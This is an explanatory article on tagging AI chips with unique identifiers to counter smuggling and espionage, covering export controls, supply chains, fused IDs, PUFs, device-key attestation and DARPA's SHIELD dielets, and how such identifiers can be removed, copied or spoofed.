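# Unique identifiers on AI chips: how tagging works and what it could do against smuggling and espionage

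## What chip tagging is and where the idea came from

Chip tagging is a proposed way of keeping track of the processors that run artificial intelligence. Each chip would carry an identifier, a mark, number or secret that no other chip of its model has, and a registry would record who holds the chip and each transfer. Supporters want it chiefly to counter smuggling. The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but many chips reach China without one. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, conceded in December 2026 that smugglers were getting machines with its chips into China, as Mollman reported in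 *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

An AI chip, as the term is used here, is a processor built for data centres and for training or running AI models. The term excludes the chips in cars and household appliances, as well as gaming chips, some of which are about as powerful but exchange data with one another more slowly. In 2023 an essay in the magazine Asterisk put the price of an H100, or of the older A100, at $10,000 to $40,000. Server makers commonly put eight in one machine, so a single machine could hold $80,000 to $320,000 worth of chips. Governments worry about chips traded in bulk, because a laboratory needs thousands or even tens of thousands of them to develop a frontier model, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

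### From the factory to the user

People use "chip" for several objects that sit one inside another. The innermost is the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Nvidia designs its dies, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. The die then goes into a package. In today's leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, TSMC sets the die beside stacks of fast memory on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that connects them. The finished package goes onto a circuit board, and the boards go into a server, the machine that a data centre buys and installs in a rack.

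These levels matter because a tag identifies only the thing it is attached to. If somebody pulls the boards out of a server and ships them separately, the serial number on the server's case doesn't go with them. A number inside the die goes wherever the die goes, but nobody can read it by looking.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the die for an H100 roughly sixteen weeks before the finished product ships. After the chip is packaged and tested, Nvidia usually sells it to an intermediary rather than to the organisation that will use it. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the chain is "very complicated", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said computer makers buy the chips, combine them with other companies' components, and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers. CRN's *The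 10 Biggest Nvidia News Stories Of 2025* names seven sellers for one line of Nvidia-based servers alone, including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Some chips also pass through distributors, and then sometimes through one or more resellers. Cloud providers rent out time on the chips to customers who never see them and may live on another continent.

Nvidia has less direct knowledge of where its chips go after the first of these sales. *Segment Information*, a note in its accounts for fiscal 2026, separates direct customers, such as distributors and server makers, from indirect customers, who buy further down the supply chain. The company estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. This estimate reflects where the end customers are based, which may not be where the machines are.

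TSMC, which manufactures the chips, knows even less about where they go. Wccftech's *TSMC Claims It Cannot Guarantee Whether Its AI Chips End Up* quotes the company's statement that its role "inherently limits its visibility" of who ends up using its products. The statement followed an embarrassing case, which AleksandarK recounts in *TSMC Can't Track Where Its Chips End Up, Annual Report Admits*. TSMC had made chips for a company called Sophgo, and they later turned up inside AI accelerators from Huawei, a Chinese technology company whose hardware is under US export restrictions. The chips were diverted before they were built into finished accelerators, so a serial number on a board or server would have been added too late to catch them.

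A seller can send people to inspect goods it has sold, but only with the new owner's consent. Huang told the senators that Nvidia began to suspect Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, when it would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes. Nvidia then stopped shipping to Megaspeed, The Straits Times reported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Software could not have inspected those servers either, because boxed servers have no power.

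### What US export controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the export controls on AI chips. It released the first controls on 7 October 2022 and followed them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They apply to chips above set levels of performance. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send these chips to three groups of countries, one of which is made up of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes customers with US headquarters. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which a lawfully sold chip is moved to a buyer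 or country that isn't allowed to have it. The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that such arrangements would otherwise let customers get around the limits on physical shipments.

Chips that require an export licence can be sold lawfully if the licence is granted. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), changed how the agency judges applications for certain chips, and the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a successor to the H100, to China. An Nvidia chip in a Shanghai data centre may therefore be there lawfully. To find out, an official would have to know which individual chip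 it is and who had permission to receive it. In 2023, CNAS wrote that BIS had "no reliable way of knowing" where exported chips ought to be.

### A tag and a record

An identifier becomes useful when somebody reads it and compares it with a record. On its own, it does not stop anyone from moving or using the chip. It does not send an alert when the chip crosses a border, and most kinds do not show where the chip is.

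For example, a registry might list chip number 4471 as the property of a cloud company in Malaysia. If an inspector reads the numbers on the chips in the company's racks and finds 4471, the inspection matches the record. If 4471 is missing, the company has to explain why. The registry can also help trace a chip that turns up elsewhere. If customs officers find 4471 in a crate in Hong Kong, they can look up who last reported holding it and question them. That holder may not be the culprit, because they may have sold the chip in good faith to someone who didn't report the purchase.

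Tagging requires both inspections and an up-to-date registry. If no one opens the crate, no one reads the number 4471, and if the registry is empty or years out of date, customs officers have no reliable record to check the number against.

Remote rental is another form of evasion, and even a perfect tag and registry would miss it. If the Malaysian company rents chip 4471 to a customer in Beijing, the chip stays in its rack and matches its record at every check. The November 2026 rule is partly concerned with such remote customers, but the tag and registry identify only the hardware and its holder.

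### The 2024 proposal

The best-known version of the idea is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). This long report has nineteen authors, most prominently from OpenAI, the University of Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The essay in Asterisk and the working paper from CNAS had already suggested a registry in 2023, the latter in October.

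The report argues that governments who want some control over AI should focus on the hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and a chip that one company is using is not available to another. Very few firms can make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands could supply. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors at the time. This concentration makes a registry much easier to keep, because nearly every chip worth recording comes from one of a handful of places.

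The registry is one of twelve policies that the report sketches, and the authors disagree considerably about which, if any, would be desirable. Governments would require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors would check to detect diversion and establish who was liable. Factories, assembly firms and cloud providers could all help to keep the chain of custody unbroken.

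The paper covers the identifier in two sentences and a footnote. It suggests that manufacturers could add a "physical unique identifier" to each chip during production, and calls how to do so cheaply without damaging the chip an "open question." The footnote offers one preliminary idea, the physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint of the chip. It also mentions that ordinary checks on end users, like those export officials already carry out, might cost less.

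Asterisk had reported a year earlier that manufacturers already put unique numbers on these chips, and that the numbers are "relatively hard to remove". This question was still open because nobody had settled how to make a number that resists a well-funded person with a reason to tamper with it, at a price manufacturers would accept.

Sastry and colleagues also raise objections to their own proposal. They ask what a corrupt or oppressive government might do with a list of everyone who owns AI chips, and whether the scheme could exempt small users. They are less worried about "ghost chips", which a factory makes but never registers. They argue that AI chips are so hard to manufacture that a secret factory could not come close to the state of the art, and they think it unlikely in practice that an existing factory would under-report its output.

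The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a press release published on 14 February 2024, the same day as the report, described the proposal somewhat differently. It said the identifier could prevent "industrial espionage" as well as smuggling, whereas the report's passage on the registry mentions diversion and smuggling but not espionage. A few paragraphs earlier, the report describes espionage as a risk of reporting computing power to regulators, because a regulator that gathered such sensitive information in one place would become an attractive target for spies. The press release also warned that tracking could lead to a black market in ghost chips, a much more pessimistic view of them than the report's.

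A day later, The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024) opened with the risk of "AI espionage by hostile nations", whereas the press release had mentioned industrial espionage lower down. The article also described the registry as a record of the chips' locations, although the report proposed only a record of transfers. Neither the press release nor the article explains how a number on a chip would hinder a spy. A tag at least travels with a smuggled chip, but a spy can steal a chip's design, or the model running on it, without moving any hardware.

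The smuggling claim has the more obvious logic, and by the end of 2026 the industry was also more receptive to it. In his written testimony to senators, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia had deployed its own software to help detect it. But obvious logic doesn't show that tagging works against smuggling or spying. That depends on whether a smuggler with a decent workshop can remove, copy or forge the identifier. It also depends on whether anyone will read an identifier that survives, since the chip may be in a warehouse whose owner doesn't want it read. Finally, it depends on whether reading the identifier changes what smugglers or spies do, or whether they just accept losing the occasional shipment.

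## Engineering designs: from printed labels to cryptographic keys

A smuggler can defeat an identifier by removing it or by making another device pass for the chip. A sticker is vulnerable to both. A number burned into the silicon is hard to remove but easy to copy, because anyone who can read it can reproduce it. Engineers counter copying by putting a secret inside the chip and checking that the chip holds it without revealing it. Most of these designs already exist on AI chips in some form.

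### Labels and laser marks

The simplest identifier is a sticker. Nvidia prints a serial number and a bar code on each of its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips it adapted for AI). *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (Nvidia, 2023) directs customers to the rear plate, near the bracket that holds the card in its slot. The position varies, but Nvidia says the number "will always be printed and visible", whatever the model.

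Anyone can read a printed label, even when the board has no power, but they have to be next to the board, usually with the server or the box open. The label proves only that somebody once stuck it there, because people can remove a label with a little solvent or print another.

Manufacturers also mark the package around the die, with ink or a laser that burns characters into the surface. A laser mark won't peel off, but someone can grind it away and burn in a new one. IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for American engineers, describes how counterfeiters of ordinary chips erase the markings on cheap parts and re-mark them as expensive ones. It cites a Florida firm that sold the US Defense Department more than $15 million worth of re-marked chips.

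That trade prompted much of the work on stronger identifiers. A counterfeiter has to fool the buyer, who has every reason to check the part. The buyer of a smuggled H100, by contrast, knows that the chip is genuine and doesn't care what number is on it. Only a third party, such as a customs officer or the manufacturer, wants to read the identifier, and the buyer and seller would both prefer that nobody did.

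### Serial numbers in board firmware

Software can also report the serial number. An administrator can use a short command in nvidia-smi, a management program that works with Nvidia's driver, to list the serial number of every GPU in the machine. In an example from Nvidia's guide, the command returns three thirteen-digit numbers for a server with three GPUs.

Operators can also read GPUs' serial numbers without going through the server's main operating system. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection, which technicians use to manage the machine remotely. On some Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers, the controller shows the GPUs' serial numbers on a web page. Redfish, a standard interface to these controllers, lets a program collect the numbers, so an operator could inventory the GPUs in a whole data centre without opening any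 cases. Nvidia cautions that some servers lack a controller and that some controllers can't list the numbers.

Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi describes the InfoROM, a small permanent store on the GPU board that holds configuration data. The factory programs the board's part number into it, according to Nvidia's *Device Queries*, and the serial number is probably kept there too. The manual calls the serial number "immutable", which is fair for ordinary use because nvidia-smi has no command for changing it. But the manual also refers to the InfoROM version "flashed on the board", a term engineers normally use for rewritable memory.

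The number also belongs to the board, and Nvidia warns that several GPUs on one board may share it. If somebody moves a GPU to another board, the number stays with the old board. The command's output also passes through software on a computer that the owner controls. An inspector can learn something useful by running the command on an untouched machine, but has to trust the sender if the output arrives by email.

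### The fused chip ID

A manufacturer can number the die itself with one-time fuses. Each fuse is a tiny link in the silicon that counts as 0 while intact and 1 once blown. The blogger nacicankaya describes the usual procedure in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. The factory blows a pattern of fuses during wafer test, while the die is still part of the wafer, the silicon disc on which it was made. The pattern typically encodes the production lot, the wafer's number within the lot, and the die's coordinates on the wafer. Engineers call this number an electronic chip ID, or ECID.

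A die's identifier might be lot 52817, wafer 11, column 6, row 3. No two dies on a wafer share a position, so the identifier is unique as long as the factory records it correctly. Factories wanted such identifiers so that if chips began to fail in the field, engineers could check whether they came from the same wafer, or from the same part of several wafers.

A blown fuse can't be restored, so each binary digit of the ID can change from 0 to 1 but not back. Suppose an ID had four fuses, set to 0101, which is 5 in binary. Someone able to blow more fuses could change it to 7 (0111), 13 (1101) or 15 (1111), but not to 4 (0100) or 6 (0110), because both would require mending a fuse. An attacker could therefore ruin an ID, and might reach a few other values, but could not freely choose a new number without rebuilding parts of the circuit under a specialised microscope.

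IEEE (2013), the engineers' professional body, standardized the ECID in clause 13 of its standard 1149.1-2013. The standard also covers the test port used to read the ECID, often known as JTAG. The port has four electrical connections, for data in, data out, a clock signal and mode selection, plus an optional fifth for reset.

To read an ID, an inspector attaches an adapter to these connections on the circuit board. The inspector's computer sends in the code for an instruction one bit at a time, as IEEE's working group describes. The instruction is ECIDCODE, which reads out an identifier unique to each die, according to Keysight's *New IEEE Standards for Board and System Tests*. The bits of the ID then come out one after another on the data-out connection. The tools cost under $250 when the standard came out, according to IEEE-USA InSight. C.J. Clark, who chaired the group that wrote the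 standard, compared the IDs to serial numbers on banknotes, because buyers could check the IDs in a shipment against a list of stolen ones.

This method doesn't require opening the package, which is useful at customs. But the chip needs power, and the connections must be accessible and working. They may not be on Nvidia's recent chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, explains that the GPU disables JTAG access when it runs in confidential mode.

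Some AI chips may also lack an ECID in the standard format, although the blog's title suggests they all have one. nacicankaya argues from industry practice, and would be surprised if TSMC had neither standard IDs nor its own equivalent. That inference is sensible, because a factory making dies worth thousands of dollars each needs some way to trace their faults, but it remains unconfirmed. A factory's private format would also be of little use to an inspector who couldn't decode it. The standard is changing too. A standards retailer lists the 2013 edition as withdrawn, and Siemens' *JTAG family update* describes work on a revision, which IEEE expects every ten years for standards in active use.

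A fused ID is good evidence of which die is in front of an inspector, but much weaker evidence when the chip is checked remotely. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia could read the number of a chip registered to it, say 4471, sell the chip to a buyer in Shenzhen, and leave behind a cheap computer that replies "4471" whenever anyone asks. The right answer is the same every time and many people know it, so the person asking cannot tell the computer from the chip. Making the number longer or burning it deeper into the silicon would not solve this problem.

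### Physically unclonable functions

With a physically unclonable function (PUF), the idea in Sastry and colleagues' footnote, nobody writes a number into the chip at all.

A common type uses SRAM, the fast memory inside most processors. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in two small circuits that hold each other in opposite states, one on and the other off. The two halves have the same design, but manufacturing leaves one slightly stronger. When the power comes on, before any program writes to the memory, the stronger half usually turns on and the other stays off, so the cell starts at the same value each time. In a minority of cells, the halves are so evenly matched that the result is random. The starting values of a few thousand cells form a pattern unique to that chip, and even the factory that made it couldn't produce a second chip with the same pattern.

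The chip's maker has to record this fingerprint once, in a step called enrolment. *DUFT* (2026), a paper on SRAM fingerprints in small microcontrollers, sets out a typical procedure. The device reads its memory many times and marks the cells that give the same value every time. It records their values and calculates error-correcting data from them, block by block. It then stores a map of the stable cells and the error-correcting data, and discards the fingerprint.

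A simpler scheme stores the fingerprint in a registry and compares later readings with it. The readings never match perfectly. Changes in temperature and voltage, along with ageing, flip about 1% to 5% of the bits on a single device, according to *PDF* (2026), a paper that uses PUFs to trace copied AI models. In a 256-bit fingerprint, 5% is about 13 bits. Bits from two different chips match only by chance, so their fingerprints differ in about half the bits, or 128. The registry can therefore treat a reading as coming from the same chip if it differs from the stored fingerprint in 64 bits or fewer. *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (2016) describes a working system that accepts chips by a rule of this kind.

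If the bits behave like fair, independent coin tosses, the number of differences between two chips has a standard deviation of 8 (half the square root of 256). The threshold is then eight standard deviations below the average, and the chance of a second chip passing as the first is roughly 1 in 4 quadrillion. A registry of a million chips contains about 500 billion pairs, so the chance of even one mix-up among them would be around 1 in 8,000.

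In actual circuits, some cells favour 1 over 0, and neighbouring cells can be related, so a fingerprint contains less information than its length suggests. *PDF* gives the example of a 10-bit PUF that can distinguish only about 256 devices, as many as an 8-bit number, instead of 1,024. Errors can also come in clusters, so *DUFT* bases its error correction on the measured spread of errors. One of the microcontrollers it covers needed more than twice as much correction as another for the same block size. *SRAM PUF*, by Synopsys, which sells the technology, puts average noise below about 15% across millions of measurements. That would be up to 38 bits in 256, still well under 64.

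A strict threshold rejects genuine chips on a hot day, while a loose one makes forgery easier. *Set-based Obfuscation for Strong PUFs against Machine Learning Attacks* (2018) works through a smaller case, in which 5% of a genuine chip's bits flip and the server tolerates up to ten errors. The genuine chip then passes about 99.9% of the time.

#### Turning a noisy fingerprint into a key

The chip can also use its fingerprint as a secret key, but a single wrong bit makes the key useless. The device therefore stores extra information at enrolment, called helper data, and uses it to correct later readings. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) gives the general method, and a three-bit example can illustrate it.

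Say the enrolled reading is 101. The device picks one of two codewords at random, 000 or 111, and gets 111. It compares the codeword with the reading and stores a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives helper data of 010. Months later the memory comes up as 100, with the last bit wrong. The device flips the middle bit, where the helper data has a 1, and gets 110. That is closer to 111 than to 000, so the device decodes it as 111. Flipping the middle bit of 111 gives back 101, the original reading.

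A thief who finds the helper data learns that the reading was either 101 or 010, but can't tell which, so the device can keep the helper data in unprotected memory. This scheme uses three memory cells for each secret bit, so a 256-bit key would take 768 cells. Practical codes are more efficient, but they also use more cells than they yield secret bits. According to *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026), firmware takes the reading early in start-up, and the original fingerprint no longer exists anywhere for a thief to steal.

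#### Challenges instead of one fixed answer

If a chip sent the same 256 bits every time it was questioned, an eavesdropper could record and replay them, as with a serial number. Designers can avoid this by using a PUF that gives a different response to each question, or challenge. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), a survey, calls these strong PUFs. In one type, the arbiter PUF, two copies of a signal race through the chip, and each bit of the challenge decides whether their paths cross at one stage. A circuit at the end detects which copy arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, too many for anyone to record all the responses. Before the chip ships, the maker stores the responses to a sample of challenges, and the registry later uses each of those challenges once. An attacker may instead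 train a program to predict the responses.

Nvidia does not advertise its GPUs as containing PUFs, but researchers have looked for natural ones. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015) reported usable fingerprints in the memory of Nvidia GPUs of that time. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) fingerprinted modern AI chips with software alone. Their program makes the many small processors inside a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. It records the order in which they get there, which differs from chip to chip. A number called a seed changes the delays and which processors compete, so each seed works as a fresh challenge.

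The researchers tested the fingerprinting method on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with two seeds per chip and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in all. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. They stored eight of every ten runs as reference fingerprints and used the other two as tests. The closest reference fingerprint came from the right chip 98.8% of the time with one test run, and every time when they took the better match from two test runs.

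This result is encouraging, but the sample was only 24 chips, and telling apart a million would be much harder. Tee and Happel also acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable over a chip's lifetime, after transport, or across a range of temperatures. Another timing method, in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), gave nearly identical readings while the GPU was under heavy load. But the paper compared only two GPUs, of different models, so it doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

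Software fingerprinting is the only strong design that needs no change to the hardware. Tee and Happel would take the fingerprints before sale, when everybody agrees which chip is which. Chips already in use are harder to enrol, because the owner decides which chip to present for measurement.

### Device keys and certificates

A device key gives an exact answer instead of a close match, and it is the strongest design that manufacturers already put on AI chips. It uses public-key cryptography, which pairs a private key that stays inside the chip with a public key that anyone can have. The chip signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

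Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 during production, and its certificate authority issues a certificate for the matching public key, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. The fuses may be much like those that hold a chip ID, but the wiring around them differs. A chip ID sits in a register that outputs it on request, while a private key feeds a protected circuit that uses it to sign data and outputs only the signatures.

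The certificate is a short file, signed by the maker, which certifies that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. Makers usually arrange their certificates in a chain. For its network switches, Nvidia documents a root authority, an intermediate authority below it, then one for each manufacturing facility, and finally the certificate of the individual device. Anyone who trusts the root can verify every certificate beneath it. If a thief stole one factory's signing key, Nvidia could in principle revoke that factory's certificates without affecting the others.

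Suppose a registry official wants to check chip 4471 from another country. The exchange, known as attestation, goes as follows.

1. The official's server picks a long random number that it has never used before and sends it to the machine that holds the chip.
2. The chip puts this number into a report, together with measurements of the firmware it is running, and signs the report with its private key.
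3. The machine returns the report, the signature and the chip's certificate.
4. The server follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root and checks that Nvidia hasn't cancelled any of them.
5. Using the public key in the certificate, the server checks the signature. It also confirms that the report contains the number it has just sent, and compares the firmware measurements with the values that Nvidia publishes.
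6. The server looks up the public key in the registry and finds that it belongs to chip 4471.

A recording of an earlier exchange would not help a cheat, as an example with very small numbers shows. Suppose the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the challenge 4, the chip raises it to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The server cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the challenge, so the signature is valid. Next time the server sends 5. A cheat who replays 16 fails because the server's calculation gives 4 again, not 5. The correct answer is 14, which the cheat needs the private key to produce.

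With numbers this small, anybody could work out the 7 from the 3 and the 33. Real keys are so large that nobody has a practical way to do it. The example is a small version of RSA, an older signature method. The H100 uses a method based on elliptic curves, which involves different arithmetic, but the exchange has the same form.

Nvidia runs a remote service that verifies these reports, so customers don't have to write the checking software themselves. Other companies build on this service. According to Intel's documentation, for instance, its Trust Authority verifies the evidence from a server's main processor itself but forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia, and a single request can cover up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the findings that verification produces, including whether the firmware details in the certificate match the report, whether the signatures on the reference values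 are valid, and a warning if Nvidia has put the certificate on hold.

A correct reply proves that a device with chip 4471's private key received this particular challenge and answered it. It doesn't show who owns the chip, and it gives no information about the chip's location unless someone also measures how long the reply took. Like any electronic check, this one works only if the chip is switched on and the operator passes the messages along. If the operator ignores the challenge, the verifier learns only that he didn't respond.

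Nvidia designed attestation for confidential computing, a feature that protects a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre, and this affects how far anyone can rely on it against smugglers. The customer wants the check to work and will take the job elsewhere if it fails, but in a smuggling case the person who has the chip wants it to fail. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that the design does not address. A private key can't simply be read out, but it exists as a physical pattern in the silicon, and a well-equipped laboratory may be able to find it.

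The circuits cost little on a chip of this size, but installing keys securely adds to the cost. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon describes a 2020 study of doing final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms to support location tracking. This would have raised the price of a microcontroller from $2 to $5, so Infineon now relies on a key that it inserts at its factory. An extra $3 would ruin the business case for a $2 part, but even $300 would add little to the price of an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

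### Separate tags: DARPA's SHIELD

All the electronic designs described so far use the chip or its board, but a manufacturer could also add a separate tag. The most ambitious attempt came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which wanted to keep counterfeit parts out of military equipment. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes its SHIELD programme, which aimed to put a microscopic security chip inside the packaging of ordinary chips.

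The tag, which its designers call a dielet, is a square 100 micrometres across, smaller than a grain of fine sand. DARPA planned for each one to hold up to 100,000 transistors, a two-way radio and sensors to detect tampering. The dielet has no battery and gets its power by radio from a handheld reader held close to it.

In *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, Kane, Braun and colleagues describe the version built at the research institute SRI International. During wafer testing, the maker programs each dielet with a 64-bit ID and a secret 256-bit key, and records both on a central server. To check a part, a reader connects the dielet to that server over the internet, and the dielet must use its key to answer a challenge correctly. The check takes one or two seconds. The team embedded a dielet in the package of a Xilinx programmable chip and authenticated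 it with a reader linked to an Android device.

DARPA also wanted the tag to be hard to transfer. The tag's sensors need no power, so they can register an attempt to open the package or unsolder the chip even while the part is in storage. The dielet is fragile by design, so anyone who tries to lift it out will probably break it.

In SHIELD, each dielet shares its secret key with the server, so anyone who stole the server's database could imitate every tag in it. A registry of device keys, by contrast, needs only the public keys, so someone who stole it would learn which chips exist, and perhaps who owns them, but could not forge a signature.

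A dielet's great advantage is that it works when the main chip has no power. The servers that Megaspeed kept in their boxes could not have responded to an attestation request, but if they had contained dielets, an inspector could have opened the boxes and checked them by holding a SHIELD reader's probe close enough. An AI chip normally sits under a large metal heat sink, which could make that difficult. The dielet also identifies only the package around it, so it would not have helped identify the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo and that ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

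Leef of DARPA told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that a dielet costs less than one cent, while existing security devices cost 25 cents or more. The dielet's price, which excludes the readers and the server, was not the obstacle. The programme is now complete, and DARPA keeps its web page only for reference.

### What current chips carry

Software can read at least three identifying numbers from Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's manual lists a serial number, a UUID (a unique identifier that appears on no label) and a 64-bit Per Device Identifier. According to the programming documentation on Docs.rs, the Per Device Identifier is available on Pascal and newer GPUs. Pascal dates from 2016, so the A100s and H100s already in use have one. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a user who had looked through many examples concluded that GeForce gaming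 cards report no serial number, and suggested using the UUID instead.

Anyone who can run nvidia-smi on the machine can read these numbers, which means the owner, the operator and often a customer who rents the whole GPU. The operator's technicians also have access to the management controller. A government has no access of its own, and Nvidia learns the numbers of installed chips only if someone sends them or runs software that sends them.

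Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which include the H100, the H200 and their successors, have the device key. Nvidia's list of attestation findings also mentions Ampere, the generation of the A100, so at least some older chips can apparently produce a report. Nobody can read the private key from outside the chip, but outsiders can check what it signs using certificates that Nvidia provides through a public web service.

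AMD's *Identifier Queries* describes a "device id" that names only the type of chip, so two accelerators of the same model return the same value. AMD warns programmers not to use it to tell devices apart and refers them to the PCI identifier, which distinguishes the cards within a machine. But the PCI identifier describes a card's position on the server's internal connections, so it can change when somebody moves the card. A registry would need the serial number or the unique ID, for which AMD's software has separate queries.

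Google makes AI chips and runs many of them in its own data centres. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that the company uses a hardware-based system to verify remotely that chips in those data centres have not been compromised. This shows that large-scale checking is practical, but because Google owns, operates and checks the chips itself, the system doesn't give outside inspectors any information. CNAS also found that chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that remote verification would need, but it called for considerable hardening before anyone relied on them against a well-funded attacker with physical access.

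| Design | Permanence | Resistance to copying | Remote reading | Cost | On AI chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label or laser mark | Low: a label peels off, and a mark can be ground away | Very low | No | Negligible | Yes |
| Serial number in board firmware | Moderate: stays with the board, in memory that may be rewritable | Low: anyone who reads it can repeat it | Yes, through the operator's software | Negligible | Yes, on Nvidia's data-centre boards |
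| Fused chip ID | High: fuses can't be restored | Low at a distance, high when an inspector reads the chip directly | Only if software passes it on | Very low: part of wafer testing | Probably, though not always in the standard format |
| PUF | High: part of the silicon, though readings drift | High if each challenge is new, low if the answer is fixed | Yes | Low for circuits, plus the work of enrolment | Not as an advertised feature; software fingerprints work in small trials |
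| Device key with certificate | High: fused into the die | High: the key never leaves the chip | Yes, if the chip is on and the operator cooperates | Low for circuits, plus secure programming | Yes, on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips |
| SHIELD dielet | High: breaks if removed | High, as long as the server's keys stay secret | No: a reader must be close by | Under one cent each, plus readers and a server | No |

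## Security testing: how hard identifiers are to remove, copy or forge

An identifier can fail in four ways. Someone can remove it, corrupt it so that it matches no record, copy it to another device, or leave it intact but move the chip and have the chip respond to an official's checks as if it were still in its original location. A defence against one of these failures may not prevent the others.

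### Four ways to fail

Removal is mainly a risk for labels and laser marks. Nobody can remove a fused ID or a PUF from a die without destroying the die, but an owner can get a similar result by leaving the chip switched off or blocking its replies. A missing identifier, such as a ground-off marking, at least gives customs officers reason to suspect that someone was hiding something, even if they can't tell whose chip it was.

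Serial numbers in rewritable memory are vulnerable to corruption. Fused IDs are less so, but someone with the right electrical access can still blow extra fuses, turning 0s into 1s. A manufacturer can make this detectable by also burning in the number of 0s in the ID. For example, the ID 0101 has two 0s, so the recorded count is 010 in binary. If an attacker changes the ID to 0111, the count should become 001, but that would require restoring a blown fuse. This check works for any ID because blowing fuses can only lower the number of 0s in the ID and can only raise the recorded count. The method is called a Berger code, and it needs just seven extra fuses for a 64-bit ID.

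Any identifier that people can read and repeat is vulnerable to copying. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn inspectors that someone could move a serial number from one chip to another, or make a replica that carries the right number. They suggest screening chips by serial number, then confirming a chip's identity through attestation while it is powered on. Attestation works only while the device key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that someone who extracts the key can use other chips to impersonate the original and report a false location.

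Every design that an official reads remotely, including PUFs and device keys, is vulnerable to a chip answering from somewhere else. If chip 4471 has been moved to Shenzhen, a server in Malaysia can forward the official's challenge to it and send back its reply. The signature is genuine and the random number is fresh, so the reply passes all the registry's checks. A longer key would not help. To detect this, the official has to measure how long the reply took, or send someone to the rack to unplug the network cables and repeat the challenge.

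### When the owner is the attacker

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that the users of tagged chips may themselves be the attackers. They have far more freedom than an intruder. A burglar in a data centre has minutes before a guard arrives, while a smuggler who owns the chips can study them for months, ruin a few while practising and buy more, without anyone reporting the tampering.

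Chipmakers have mostly designed their security to stop outside intruders rather than someone who has the hardware in hand. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that researchers had shown how someone with physical access could defeat attestation on current Intel and AMD server processors and, through them, on Nvidia's GPUs. Intel (2025) responded that it still considered such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD took the same position. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the weakness affects several generations of Intel server processors, and Intel can't fix it by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

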